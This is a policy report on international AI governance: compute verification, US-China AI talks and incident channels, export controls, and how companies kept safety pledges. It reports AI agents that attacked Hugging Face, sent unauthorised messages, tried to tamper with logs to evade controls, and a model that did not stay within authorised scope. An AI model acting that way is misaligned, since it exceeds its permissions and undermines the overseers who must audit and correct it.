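| Timing of signals | A chip's approximate location | Near-term | Shows where the chip is, not what it does |
| Counters built into chips | Operations performed | Needs research and development | 18 months to 4 years to develop, then 4 years to spread widely |
| Repeating parts of training | Whether a declared run produced a given model | Needs research and development | No secure, efficient method yet |
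| Joint digital approval by several governments | Whether all of them authorised a run | Speculative | No prototype |

If chipmakers started in December 2026, counters would be in wide use between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack et al., 2025) is more optimistic. It argues that, with a serious effort, states could verify rules on AI development in data centres within a few years, and that they could verify some agreements with existing hardware. The estimates don't necessarily conflict, because inspectors could attach sensors to existing data centres without waiting for companies to replace their chips.

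Ansari argues that such devices don't have to be impossible to defeat. Nuclear inspectors use seals that are hard to break without leaving evidence. A similar standard for AI would let other states respond to tampering, although they would have to do so before the secret model was finished.

### Finding a training run does not show whether a model is safe

Even if inspectors could account for every chip in the world, they would know whether anyone had exceeded a limit on training compute, but not whether the models trained within that limit were safe. A small model might be good at designing viruses, and a large weather-forecasting model might be harmless.

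Negotiators limit training because they can't yet write a rule that directly prohibits dangerous AI. Scher and Thiergart call verifying such a rule "currently intractable" because people understand the dangers too poorly. They propose checking for large training runs instead. Baker and colleagues warn that proof of compliance with a technical rule doesn't show that the rule addresses the danger.

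Even when a developer hands over a model, evaluators have to find out what it can do. If they get it to complete a cyberattack, they know it has that ability, but if they fail, someone with more time or better software might still succeed. Test results can therefore justify stopping a release, but a model that passes may still be dangerous.

A state that wanted to cheat would exploit the weaker half of the system. It could train an efficient model in a small data centre if inspectors monitored only large ones, or withhold its best model if they tested only the models that developers submitted.

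### Which standards could start now

A common testing standard could start now with models that companies agree to share. Outside evaluators could repeat a company's tests with the same software and computing budget, and record a hash of the model so that the company couldn't later release a different one under the same name. Two governments could do this without letting each other into their data centres, but each would have to trust the other's evaluators or repeat the work.

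States could also exchange lists of data centres above 10 megawatts and compare them with satellite images. If they allowed inspectors in, they could agree to switch off particular sites and check that those sites stayed off. A ceiling on training compute would be harder to enforce. Within a cooperative country, regulators could compare a company's figures with its chip purchases, electricity bills and computing records. Between rivals, a high ceiling would offer some protection against very large violations, but enforcing a low one would require finding sites that current methods miss.

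Checking whether a company follows rules on its internal behaviour requires someone inside the company. An embedded evaluator could check computer logs to see whether the company had waited 60 days before using a new model for research, or had reported an incident on time. Fist and colleagues describe a bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, that would require companies to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, including those involving internal use. An employee who knew of an unreported incident could expose it if the law protected whistleblowers. Officials in other countries would have no comparable way to find out unless the agreement also gave foreign evaluators access.

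A perplexity limit could start as a reporting rule within each company, with an outside auditor running the same test on every new model. Comparing limits across companies would first require a common text and a measure such as bits per byte. Nobody could yet verify that a model is safe or fully monitorable, or that a rival isn't hiding a medium-sized training run in an ordinary building.

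## Whether the United States and China can agree

In the autumn of 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold regular talks on AI and to warn each other of serious incidents. They did not agree to limit the training or release of AI systems, or the pace of development. Shared tests, chip counts and inspections are useful between rivals only if both want them, and so far both governments want much less than treaty advocates do.

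### What the two governments have announced

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng, who normally negotiate over trade, led the first round of talks in September, according to United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges candid, in-depth and constructive. President Xi Jinping then met President Trump at the White House on 24 September, and each government published its own account within two days.

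ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the American and Chinese texts. The American text announces a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, and a communication channel for "SI incidents". The Chinese text has almost the same wording but refers to a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and "AI incidents". The White House said both leaders had agreed to use the new term, "Super Intelligence".

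The difference in terms is mostly political, since the US government defines "superintelligence" the way it used to define "AI". But an official who took "superintelligence" in its usual sense might think the channel did not cover an ordinary hacking agent.

Neither government has said publicly what counts as an incident. The United States had proposed alerts for incidents that threaten national security, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that it is unclear what each side would have to tell the other. As of 17 November, nobody had said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (EconoTimes, 2026).

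In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent described a somewhat larger agenda. He expected the two countries to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", as quoted in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This would be cooperation on technical standards, but Bessent did not say Beijing had accepted it.

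Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders. Xi said the two countries should coordinate to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control, according to Xinhua's account in Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*. Trump told the summit that the United States opposed any "globalist regulation" of AI. Back in Washington he sounded more accommodating, announcing "joint guardrails" and saying both leaders wanted moderate safety regulations, but he gave no details (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*).

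Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the meeting includes this. Bessent first said the agreement covered "any military decisions" and then said it covered major operations. A ship's gun that automatically shoots down incoming missiles would break the first version but probably not the second. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance.

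Xi and President Biden made a narrower but firmer promise in 2024. They agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included the agreement in their written accounts.

The two sides set the next round of the dialogue for 27 November. On 24 November, the law professor Gilad Abiri proposed in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) that they next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. That would move the talks from sharing information to safety requirements, which the White House may not want. Its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has said that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

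### What China says it wants

China's main statement of principles is the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi announced in October 2023. It calls for AI to remain under human control and supports an international institution within the UN framework. It also opposes "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups" to hold back other countries' AI. A U.S.-led forum that admitted American allies first, as Sam Altman proposed, would look very much like such a group.

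In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, provisionally headquartered in Shanghai, to coordinate rules and standards and help developing countries get access to AI. Xi spoke again about openness in July 2026. Openness suits China's interests as well as its principles. Chinese laboratories publish many of their best models for anyone to download, and the argument for open access to technology also counts against American limits on chip sales.

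Beijing has rejected a slowdown, which would conflict with its economic plans. A government plan from August 2025 calls for AI agents and smart devices to reach 70% adoption by 2027 and 90% by 2030. But Chinese officials treat safety as compatible with speed. At Davos in January 2025, Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang compared AI to a car whose driver can't accelerate with confidence unless the brakes work. Trump, by contrast, told reporters after the September summit that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

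China also has more experience than the United States of making companies test models before release. Since 2023, many public chatbots in China have had to pass a security assessment, and a technical standard explains how companies should prepare for it. The standard lists 31 risks, requires a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and sets a pass rate of 90% for the answers. Many of the risks concern political content, discrimination and privacy, so a model that is good at hacking could still pass. The 2023 rules also exempt systems that a company hasn't offered to the public, so they would not apply to the kind of internal test that led to the attack on Hugging Face.

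Some prominent Chinese scientists want much more. Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award, and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of Baidu, joined Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio in a 2024 paper warning of extreme risks from AI. At a meeting in Beijing the same year, Chinese and Western researchers agreed on red lines for AI systems, including copying themselves without permission and carrying out serious cyberattacks on their own. These scientists have some access to officials but don't speak for the government.

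The heads of Chinese laboratories talk more about chips. Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. In January 2026 Justin Lin, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance that a Chinese company would overtake the leading American ones within three to five years at less than 20%. Tang Jie of Zhipu said at the same event that the gap might be widening. All three would gain from better access to chips, so they have a reason to emphasise the shortage, but they presumably also have a reason to sound optimistic to their investors.

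### Would restraint let China overtake?

Whether the two countries can agree depends largely on how far ahead the United States is. Trump said in September that the American lead was at least a year, "maybe a year and a half", and that some people put it at two. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models, which anyone can download, lag the frontier by about four months, and most of the best ones are Chinese. In January it estimated that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023.

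These estimates measure different things. Epoch's figures leave out models that American laboratories keep for internal use, and a trailing laboratory may catch up faster on benchmarks than on long research projects. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks, Kimi K3 from the Beijing company Moonshot AI scored 44 in September, according to figures that its rival Xiaomi cited. Artificial Analysis gave GPT-6 Astra 53, but nobody can reliably convert that nine-point gap into months.

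Developers that are behind can also learn from the leader's models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. A developer can train its own model to imitate the answers in such exchanges, a technique called distillation. OpenAI has made a similar accusation against DeepSeek. Anthropic and OpenAI compete with the companies they accuse, and the number of exchanges doesn't show how much the copying helped. But if it helped a great deal, Chinese laboratories would have less to copy if American companies advanced more slowly.

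The table shows how much this matters. It assumes that both countries now improve their models at the same pace, that American companies halve their pace, and that China does not try to slow down. The lead is in months of progress at the present pace.

| Share of China's pace that depends on American progress | China draws level if the lead is 4 months | China draws level if the lead is 18 months |
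|---|---|---|
| None | After 8 months | After 3 years |
| Half | After 16 months | After 6 years |
| All | Never | Never |

Amodei wants an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities. American companies could gain one extra year by working at half speed for two years, which would use up as much as 12 months of their lead over China. An 18-month lead would let them do this alone without being overtaken. A four-month lead would not, unless Chinese laboratories depended on American ones for at least two thirds of their progress. A six-week pause would use up at most six weeks of the lead. The claim that restraint would let China overtake is therefore plausible for a long American slowdown but weak for a short one.

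Trump can't easily use both of his arguments at once. If the American lead over China is as long as he says, the United States has time for some caution. If the lead is only a few months, caution is riskier, but so is failing to reach an agreement with a rival that will soon have equally dangerous models.

Bessent argues that a bigger American lead improves safety, because American laboratories provide the best defence against Chinese models. He told CNBC that any AI-based attack comes from those models, which is wrong, since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. His argument about defence is stronger, because defenders benefit from having the most capable model first. They still need time to use it before an equally capable one becomes freely available.

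### Why Amodei joins pacing to export controls

A shortage of chips could keep China's AI progress slower than America's even if its researchers are equally good. Anthropic argues that democracies have a substantial lead in computing power and should mainly avoid squandering it. When DeepSeek built a strong model cheaply in early 2025, many people concluded that chip controls had failed. Amodei disagreed in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, arguing that more efficient methods make each chip more valuable because companies spend the savings on training still smarter models. He expected that AI surpassing nearly everyone would need millions of chips, and that China could not get them if the controls held.

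Amodei combines pacing with export controls because pacing uses up some of the American lead and the controls help to preserve it. In September he wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work without sacrificing "the United States' lead in AI". If the controls work, American companies can slow down for longer before they need China's agreement.

The same reasoning makes the plan unattractive to Beijing. A centre at Fudan University in Shanghai summarised Amodei's June essay as a proposal for a coalition of the United States and its allies that would coordinate on AI risk, share supply chains and tighten chip controls. A Chinese official could fairly conclude that the United States would slow down only as much as it could without losing its lead. *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026), an editorial in the state newspaper China Daily, complained that Washington was promoting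 AI cooperation while restricting high-technology exports to China.

Four days after that editorial, and three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened the restrictions again with a rule that also covers data centres abroad where Chinese companies rent computing power. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, a Bloomberg report, says that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. The Treasury also leads the AI talks with China, which objects to these restrictions more than any others.

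Japan once accepted an arms limit that kept it behind its rivals. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 allowed it three tons of battleships for every five allowed to Britain and to the United States. The limit saved all three countries money for over a decade, but many Japanese officers resented it, and in 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave. A limit on AI that preserved the American lead might last no longer, whereas an equal limit would require the United States to give up that lead.

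Washington could offer China more chips in return for verifiable limits, but it couldn't get the chips back if China later left the agreement. Renting out computing power would be safer, because the owner can cut off access and record how many chips a customer uses. The November rule blocks much of this renting.

How well the controls work is also uncertain. Bessent said Chinese companies were ordering few of Nvidia's H200s, the most advanced chips they can buy with a licence. He attributed this to China's efforts to build its own chips, which he thinks are probably many years behind, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. If China builds enough of its own, the controls will have made an agreement harder to check. Inspectors can trace Nvidia's chips through records that America and its allies hold, but they would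 need China's cooperation to count chips from Chinese factories.

The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* disputes the assumption behind these policies, that whoever first builds something resembling AGI wins a lasting strategic advantage. Those who accept the assumption could answer that even a small chance of such an advantage is worth protecting. But China could use the same argument to justify refusing any limit that left it behind.

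### What rivals can share without helping each other

The two countries can still cooperate where neither has to trust the other's intentions much. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025), by Ben Bucknall, Saad Siddiqui and colleagues, suggests asking whether a joint project would advance dangerous abilities, reveal sensitive information or give a partner a chance to do harm. It finds that research on verification and shared protocols may be suitable, because both countries need the results and can do the research without exchanging their best models.

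By those tests, each subject of the current talks has parts that are fairly safe and parts that are not.

| Subject | Fairly safe to share | Better withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | When it happened, which systems it affected, whether the agents have stopped | Flaws that nobody has repaired; details of the model |
| Testing | Number of attempts, computing budget, scoring rules | Realistic attack simulations; dangerous biology questions |
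| Containment | Rules for isolation, logging and shutdown drills | Network plans and security settings |
| Control of models | Ways to test whether a monitor catches misbehaviour | Training methods that also make models more capable |
| Verification | Designs for seals and sensors that both sides can examine | Model files; the location of military computers |

Sharing tests is riskier than it appears, because a simulated network that scores a model automatically can also be used to train one. The developer can reward the model each time it gets further into the network. If Britain's AI Security Institute gave its hardest simulation to a foreign laboratory, the laboratory could use it to train a model that is better at hacking. Sharing only the rules for running such a test would reveal much less. Two countries could each build their own simulation, run it under the same rules, and compare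 how they interpret the results.

Safety research can have the same problem. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained AI systems on people's judgements of which behaviour was better, partly to make AI pursue what people want. The method later helped turn language models into popular products. Governments can't assume that a technique is harmless to share just because its inventors were working on safety.

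Containment practice is probably the best subject for a first agreement. A Chinese laboratory that learns to isolate its agents properly is less likely to attack an American company by accident, and it gains little that would help it build a stronger model. Veja reports that OpenAI's agents have already broken into an Australian government portal and several US government pages, so they could plausibly break into a Chinese ministry's systems too.

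In such a case, Chinese officials would have to decide whether the attack was deliberate. An American alert could be evidence of an accident but not proof, because a government that had attacked on purpose might also call it an accident. For example, the officials might initially put the chance of a deliberate attack at 30%, and expect Washington to send an alert after 90% of accidents and a false one after half of deliberate attacks. Receiving an alert would then lower their estimate to about 19%, and receiving none would raise it to about 68%. If they thought Washington was just as likely to send an alert after a deliberate attack as after an accident, an alert would not change their estimate.

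An alert is more convincing if it arrives before the victim has noticed anything, because a deliberate attacker would have little reason to reveal an undiscovered attack. Including logs that the victim could compare with its own would also help. Both depend on how quickly the company informs its government. Hugging Face disclosed the July intrusion four days before OpenAI traced it to its own agents, so an American official relying on OpenAI would have had nothing to send by then. China has required network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours since November 2025, whereas the recent American guidance on AI incidents is voluntary. A fast channel between the two governments would therefore work better if American law also required companies to report quickly.

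### Hotlines and accident agreements

Some officials and reporters have compared the AI channel to the Cold War "red telephone". The original, which Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, was a teleprinter link. During the Cuban missile crisis the year before, the Americans had needed nearly 12 hours to receive and decode a message from the Soviet leader. The link didn't limit missiles, and the two governments didn't have to trust each other to want it.

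In 1971, the United States and the Soviet Union each promised to notify the other at once of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and could create a risk of war. The AI channel still lacks a comparable rule, which could require an alert whenever an agent gets into a system in the other country without permission, or whenever a developer loses control of an agent that could do so. Such a rule wouldn't require a definition of general intelligence, and either government could adopt it without slowing development.

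Nuclear weapons also provide a precedent for sharing the general idea of a safety measure with a rival while withholding the engineering details. In 1962 an American official publicly described the coded locks that prevent people from firing a weapon without authorisation, partly so that the Soviet Union might copy the idea. In the early 1990s the Clinton administration refused a Chinese request for information on how to build such locks, because the details would have revealed too much about American weapons.

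A hotline helps only if both governments answer it. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. In July 2024, Beijing suspended nuclear arms control talks over American weapons sales to Taiwan. A tariff dispute could also interrupt the AI dialogue, because trade officials run it, and in September the presidents extended their trade truce by only two months.

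Under a 1972 agreement on incidents at sea, American and Soviet naval officers met almost every year to review recent close calls, even when relations between their governments were poor. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before an emergency. The people who test and contain AI systems in both countries could meet regularly, starting with incidents that are already public, such as the attack on Hugging Face, so that neither side would have to reveal secrets to take part.

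## What companies and governments have promised, and what they have kept

The United States and China have only just begun making each other promises about AI, so there is little record to judge. Companies have been promising governments since 2023 that they will build AI safely, and several groups of researchers have checked whether they kept those promises. The companies did fairly well at publishing documents. On measures that could slow them down or require them to reveal secrets, they did worse, or outsiders can't tell how they did.

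### Seoul

On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included Google, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the Chinese company Zhipu, now called Z.ai. Four more joined later. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (AGORA, 2024) committed each company to assess its models for severe risks, set thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable, and decide in advance what to do if a model reached them. A company that couldn't bring a risk back below the threshold would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all".

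Each company chose its own thresholds, and the text included no penalties. A company could change its approach if it publicly explained why. The easiest promise to check was that each company would publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025.

Twelve of the 20 signatories published the promised kind of safety framework, some of them late. In December 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* still listed six companies without one: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices. That leaves eight companies without the promised kind of framework, which matches the count in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). The eight include all three Chinese signatories.

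A company can publish a safety framework that promises very little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the 12 published frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would score 54%, so the field's newness doesn't fully explain the low scores.

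The frameworks were especially weak at defining how much risk a company would accept. Every company scored below 25% on this, often because its framework used words such as "severe" without a measurable condition. Many companies wrote that they "may consider" steps such as pausing development. An outsider could never show that a company had broken that promise, because the company could consider a pause and then continue development.

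These scores rate companies' documents, so a careful company may score poorly because it wrote a vague one. The researchers also worked for SaferAI, a non-profit, and based their criteria on its model of good risk management. But they published a quotation and a reason for every score, so a company that thinks its score is unfair can point to the mistake.

Between July 2023 and July 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) breaks these into 30 yes-or-no questions and scores each company on evidence it had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored 83% and Apple 13%.

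The companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. They averaged 17%, and 11 of them scored zero. Their security may have been better than the scores suggest, because companies received no credit for measures they had good reason to keep secret. Some of the 11 also build few models of their own. But the scores do show that the public couldn't tell whether most companies had kept this promise, since the White House had set up no way to monitor it. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) finds the same problem with the newer frameworks and recommends that outsiders check whether companies follow them. Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 had already promised to commission such reviews.

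### Stopping alone

The Seoul promise that matters most for a slowdown is not to develop a model whose risks a company can't control. Anthropic had already made a similar promise in September 2023, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the policy defined levels of capability and the safeguards each would require. Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

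Anthropic dropped that pledge on 24 February 2026, 29 months after making it. An executive told Time that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The new version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) relies on a safety roadmap, risk reports and external review, and puts commitments related to competitors in an appendix. Anthropic had revised the policy three more times by 26 May.

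The change has some merit. If Anthropic no longer expected to pause while its rivals went ahead, withdrawing the pledge was more honest than keeping it. Outsiders can also examine each risk report, whereas the old pledge would have mattered only in a crisis. But anyone who had relied on the pledge learned that Anthropic could rewrite it at will. The company's Seoul commitment not to develop a model with uncontrollable risks still formally stands, and the permission to change approach probably does not extend to abandoning that commitment.

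OpenAI stopped work several times in 2026 after its agents attacked Hugging Face. In August it announced that it had paused part of its latest models' training for two weeks. In September it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, a pause it says hurt it competitively. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

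OpenAI's pause shows that a leading developer can stop without an agreement, at least for a while. In November, Anthropic similarly delayed its next main training run by at least six weeks. But OpenAI stopped only after its agents had caused harm, and it alone decided how long to wait. Shelving the release didn't stop development either, since UK AISI had tested a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, by 1 December. A rival deciding in June whether to slow down could not have counted on either company to pause.

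Anthropic's reversal and OpenAI's pauses are therefore less contradictory than they look. Companies sometimes accept a loss when they can see a danger and judge at the time how much they would lose. They are much less willing to promise in advance, as a common standard is meant to require, that they will accept a loss of unknown size whatever their competitors do.

### The safety grades

Twice a year, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publishes grades for the leading developers. The July edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas. The institute's staff collected public documents and sent each company a questionnaire. Seven outside experts, including Stuart Russell and the Chinese researcher Yi Zeng, then graded the companies in the areas they knew best. The institute averaged the experts'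 grades in each area, then averaged the six areas, using the American scale where an A is worth 4 points.

| Company | Overall grade | Points | Preparation for extreme risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | F |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F |
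| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F |

The institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concludes that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have durably replaced it.

The ranking is more useful than the exact scores, because experts could weight the indicators within an area as they liked and the institute couldn't verify what companies told it. The ranking isn't neutral either, since one indicator records whether a company answered the institute's own questionnaire and another whether it endorsed the institute's call to prohibit superintelligence. But these are only two of the 37 indicators, and they can't explain the low grades for extreme risks.

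OpenAI reported on the questionnaire that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body of a serious incident. That answer looks worse in hindsight. The cut-off for evidence was 3 June, a few days after OpenAI staff first noticed their agents' unauthorised messages and about five weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control in the two-page text:

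- The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. It also makes sure that they don't hack into other systems.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that somebody fixes the problems it finds.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them.

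The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The companies accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, but the accord itself creates no legal duty. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

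The accord is better designed than the 2023 commitments in some ways. It applies to companies that train and deploy frontier models, whereas the earlier commitments also covered companies that built hardly any. Outsiders can fairly easily check whether a company has appointed an auditor and a board committee. Stelling and colleagues found gaps in both areas in the companies' frameworks, with seven of the 12 companies scoring zero on internal audit.

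It is harder to know whether the auditors will be any good. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the text names no common auditor or testing method. One company could hire a demanding evaluator and another a lenient one, and both would have kept their word. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report publicly on what they have done to meet a commitment, for example six months after making it. For this accord, that would be the end of March 2027.

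Some of what the accord describes has since happened. METR's staff began work inside Anthropic in October, and OpenAI has announced four outside evaluators. Both companies had promised these steps before the accord, so they can't be credited to it. The White House's instruction that frontier developers hire outside auditors by 31 December is more clearly a result of the accord. The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI could make these auditors' work easier to compare.

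### What governments have promised one another

Governments have held AI summits since November 2023, when 28 signatories agreed to a declaration on safety at Bletchley Park in England. In Seoul, ministers from 27 countries and the EU, though not China, went further. They aimed to develop shared thresholds for severe risks before the summit in France, according to Freshfields' *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*. They missed that deadline, and in November 2026 OpenAI was still proposing what such thresholds might measure.

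By February 2026, the summits had moved away from common limits. The declaration from that month's summit in New Delhi stresses "industry-led voluntary measures", MeriTalk reports. At the same summit, the American delegation rejected global governance in favour of "real AI sovereignty" (White House, *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit*, 2026).

The companies raised common standards again in June, when their leaders met the heads of the G7 governments in Évian. Hassabis proposed an American-led standards body that would work closely with other democracies, and Amodei urged governments to "resist the temptation to splinter". Altman told the governments not to leave their responsibilities to laboratories like his.

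Brookings saw self-interest in the offer, because companies that sell worldwide save money when every country has the same rules. Its analysts still wanted the G7 to accept the offer in an enforceable form. They cite the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 set up in 1989 to fight money laundering, as a precedent. The task force isn't based on a treaty and can't fine anyone. It assesses countries against common standards and publishes lists of those that fall short, and banks elsewhere then treat business with those countries as risky.

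An AI body could similarly list developers that refused an audit, and large customers, insurers and cloud companies might then avoid them. The pressure would be weaker on Google, which owns its data centres, so no supplier of computing power can cut it off. Much of what Brookings proposes for the standards concerns competition, such as fair access to computing power, so agreement on its plan wouldn't by itself settle how to handle dangerous models.

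The United Nations has mostly gathered and shared information so far. Its scientific panel can assess evidence but can't give orders to developers. In September Altman and Amodei briefed the Security Council, which can bind every member state, though the United States or China could veto any binding resolution.

The national testing institutes have achieved the most practical cooperation, but their access to models has been unreliable from the start. At Bletchley, four leading developers agreed to let governments test models before release. Six months later, three of them had not yet given the British institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. Access improved, and in 2026 Microsoft signed testing agreements with the British and American institutes on the same day, according to the newsletter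 Superintelligence.

The Trump administration blocked early access for UK AISI until 11 October. During the block, American companies that had promised the British such access could not provide it, even if they were willing. The Seoul text already favoured a company's "home government" as the recipient of information too sensitive to publish. For most frontier developers that is the US government, which can therefore decide what other countries learn. UK AISI has its access back, but nothing prevents the US government from blocking it again.

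### Are the binding rules converging?

GovAI describes the voluntary frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. Illinois has a similar transparency law, SB 315. Laws have also influenced the frameworks. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published fuller frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached, which suggests that upcoming laws can prompt improvements that summit promises did not.

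The rules on reporting incidents have become fairly similar, as the table shows. The EU's deadlines come from its code of practice, a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Deadline for reporting a serious incident |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, through the code of practice | In force | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |
| California, SB 53 | In force | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
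| New York, RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill in Congress | 72 hours, including incidents during internal use |

A company that must obey several of these rules can work to the shortest deadline, but agreeing on what to report is harder. California and New York both recognize only four kinds of critical safety incident. Two, the theft of a model's weights and the loss of control over a model, count only if somebody is killed or injured. Another requires harm from a catastrophic risk, which California defines as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage.

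The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody and did much less damage than that. It could qualify only as the last kind, in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with logs, but lawyers could dispute whether that was enough. The most serious known accident with frontier AI might therefore not have triggered a report in either state.

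Penalties differ far more than deadlines. In California, a large developer that breaks its own published framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation. In the EU, a developer with $20 billion in annual turnover could be fined up to $600 million. Stelling and colleagues point out that it is unclear what counts as a violation in California, and a vague framework is hard to violate. Fining developers for breaking frameworks they write themselves also gives them a reason to promise less.

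Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Mistral signed the whole European code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. The three Chinese companies in the index have taken no public position on the code. Mistral finished last in the index despite having signed the whole code.

The Trump administration wants a single set of rules for a different reason. In December 2025, Trump signed an order that was meant to protect companies from costly and inconsistent state laws, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). An executive order can't repeal state laws, and Congress hasn't passed a federal law to replace them.

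The binding rules are converging on procedure. Developers must write a framework, publish it, and report accidents quickly, but the rules don't yet set a common level of safety. A developer in California and one in France can each choose how much risk to tolerate, and regulators in either place have little basis for comparing those choices. Formal European standards to replace the code are due in August 2027 at the earliest.
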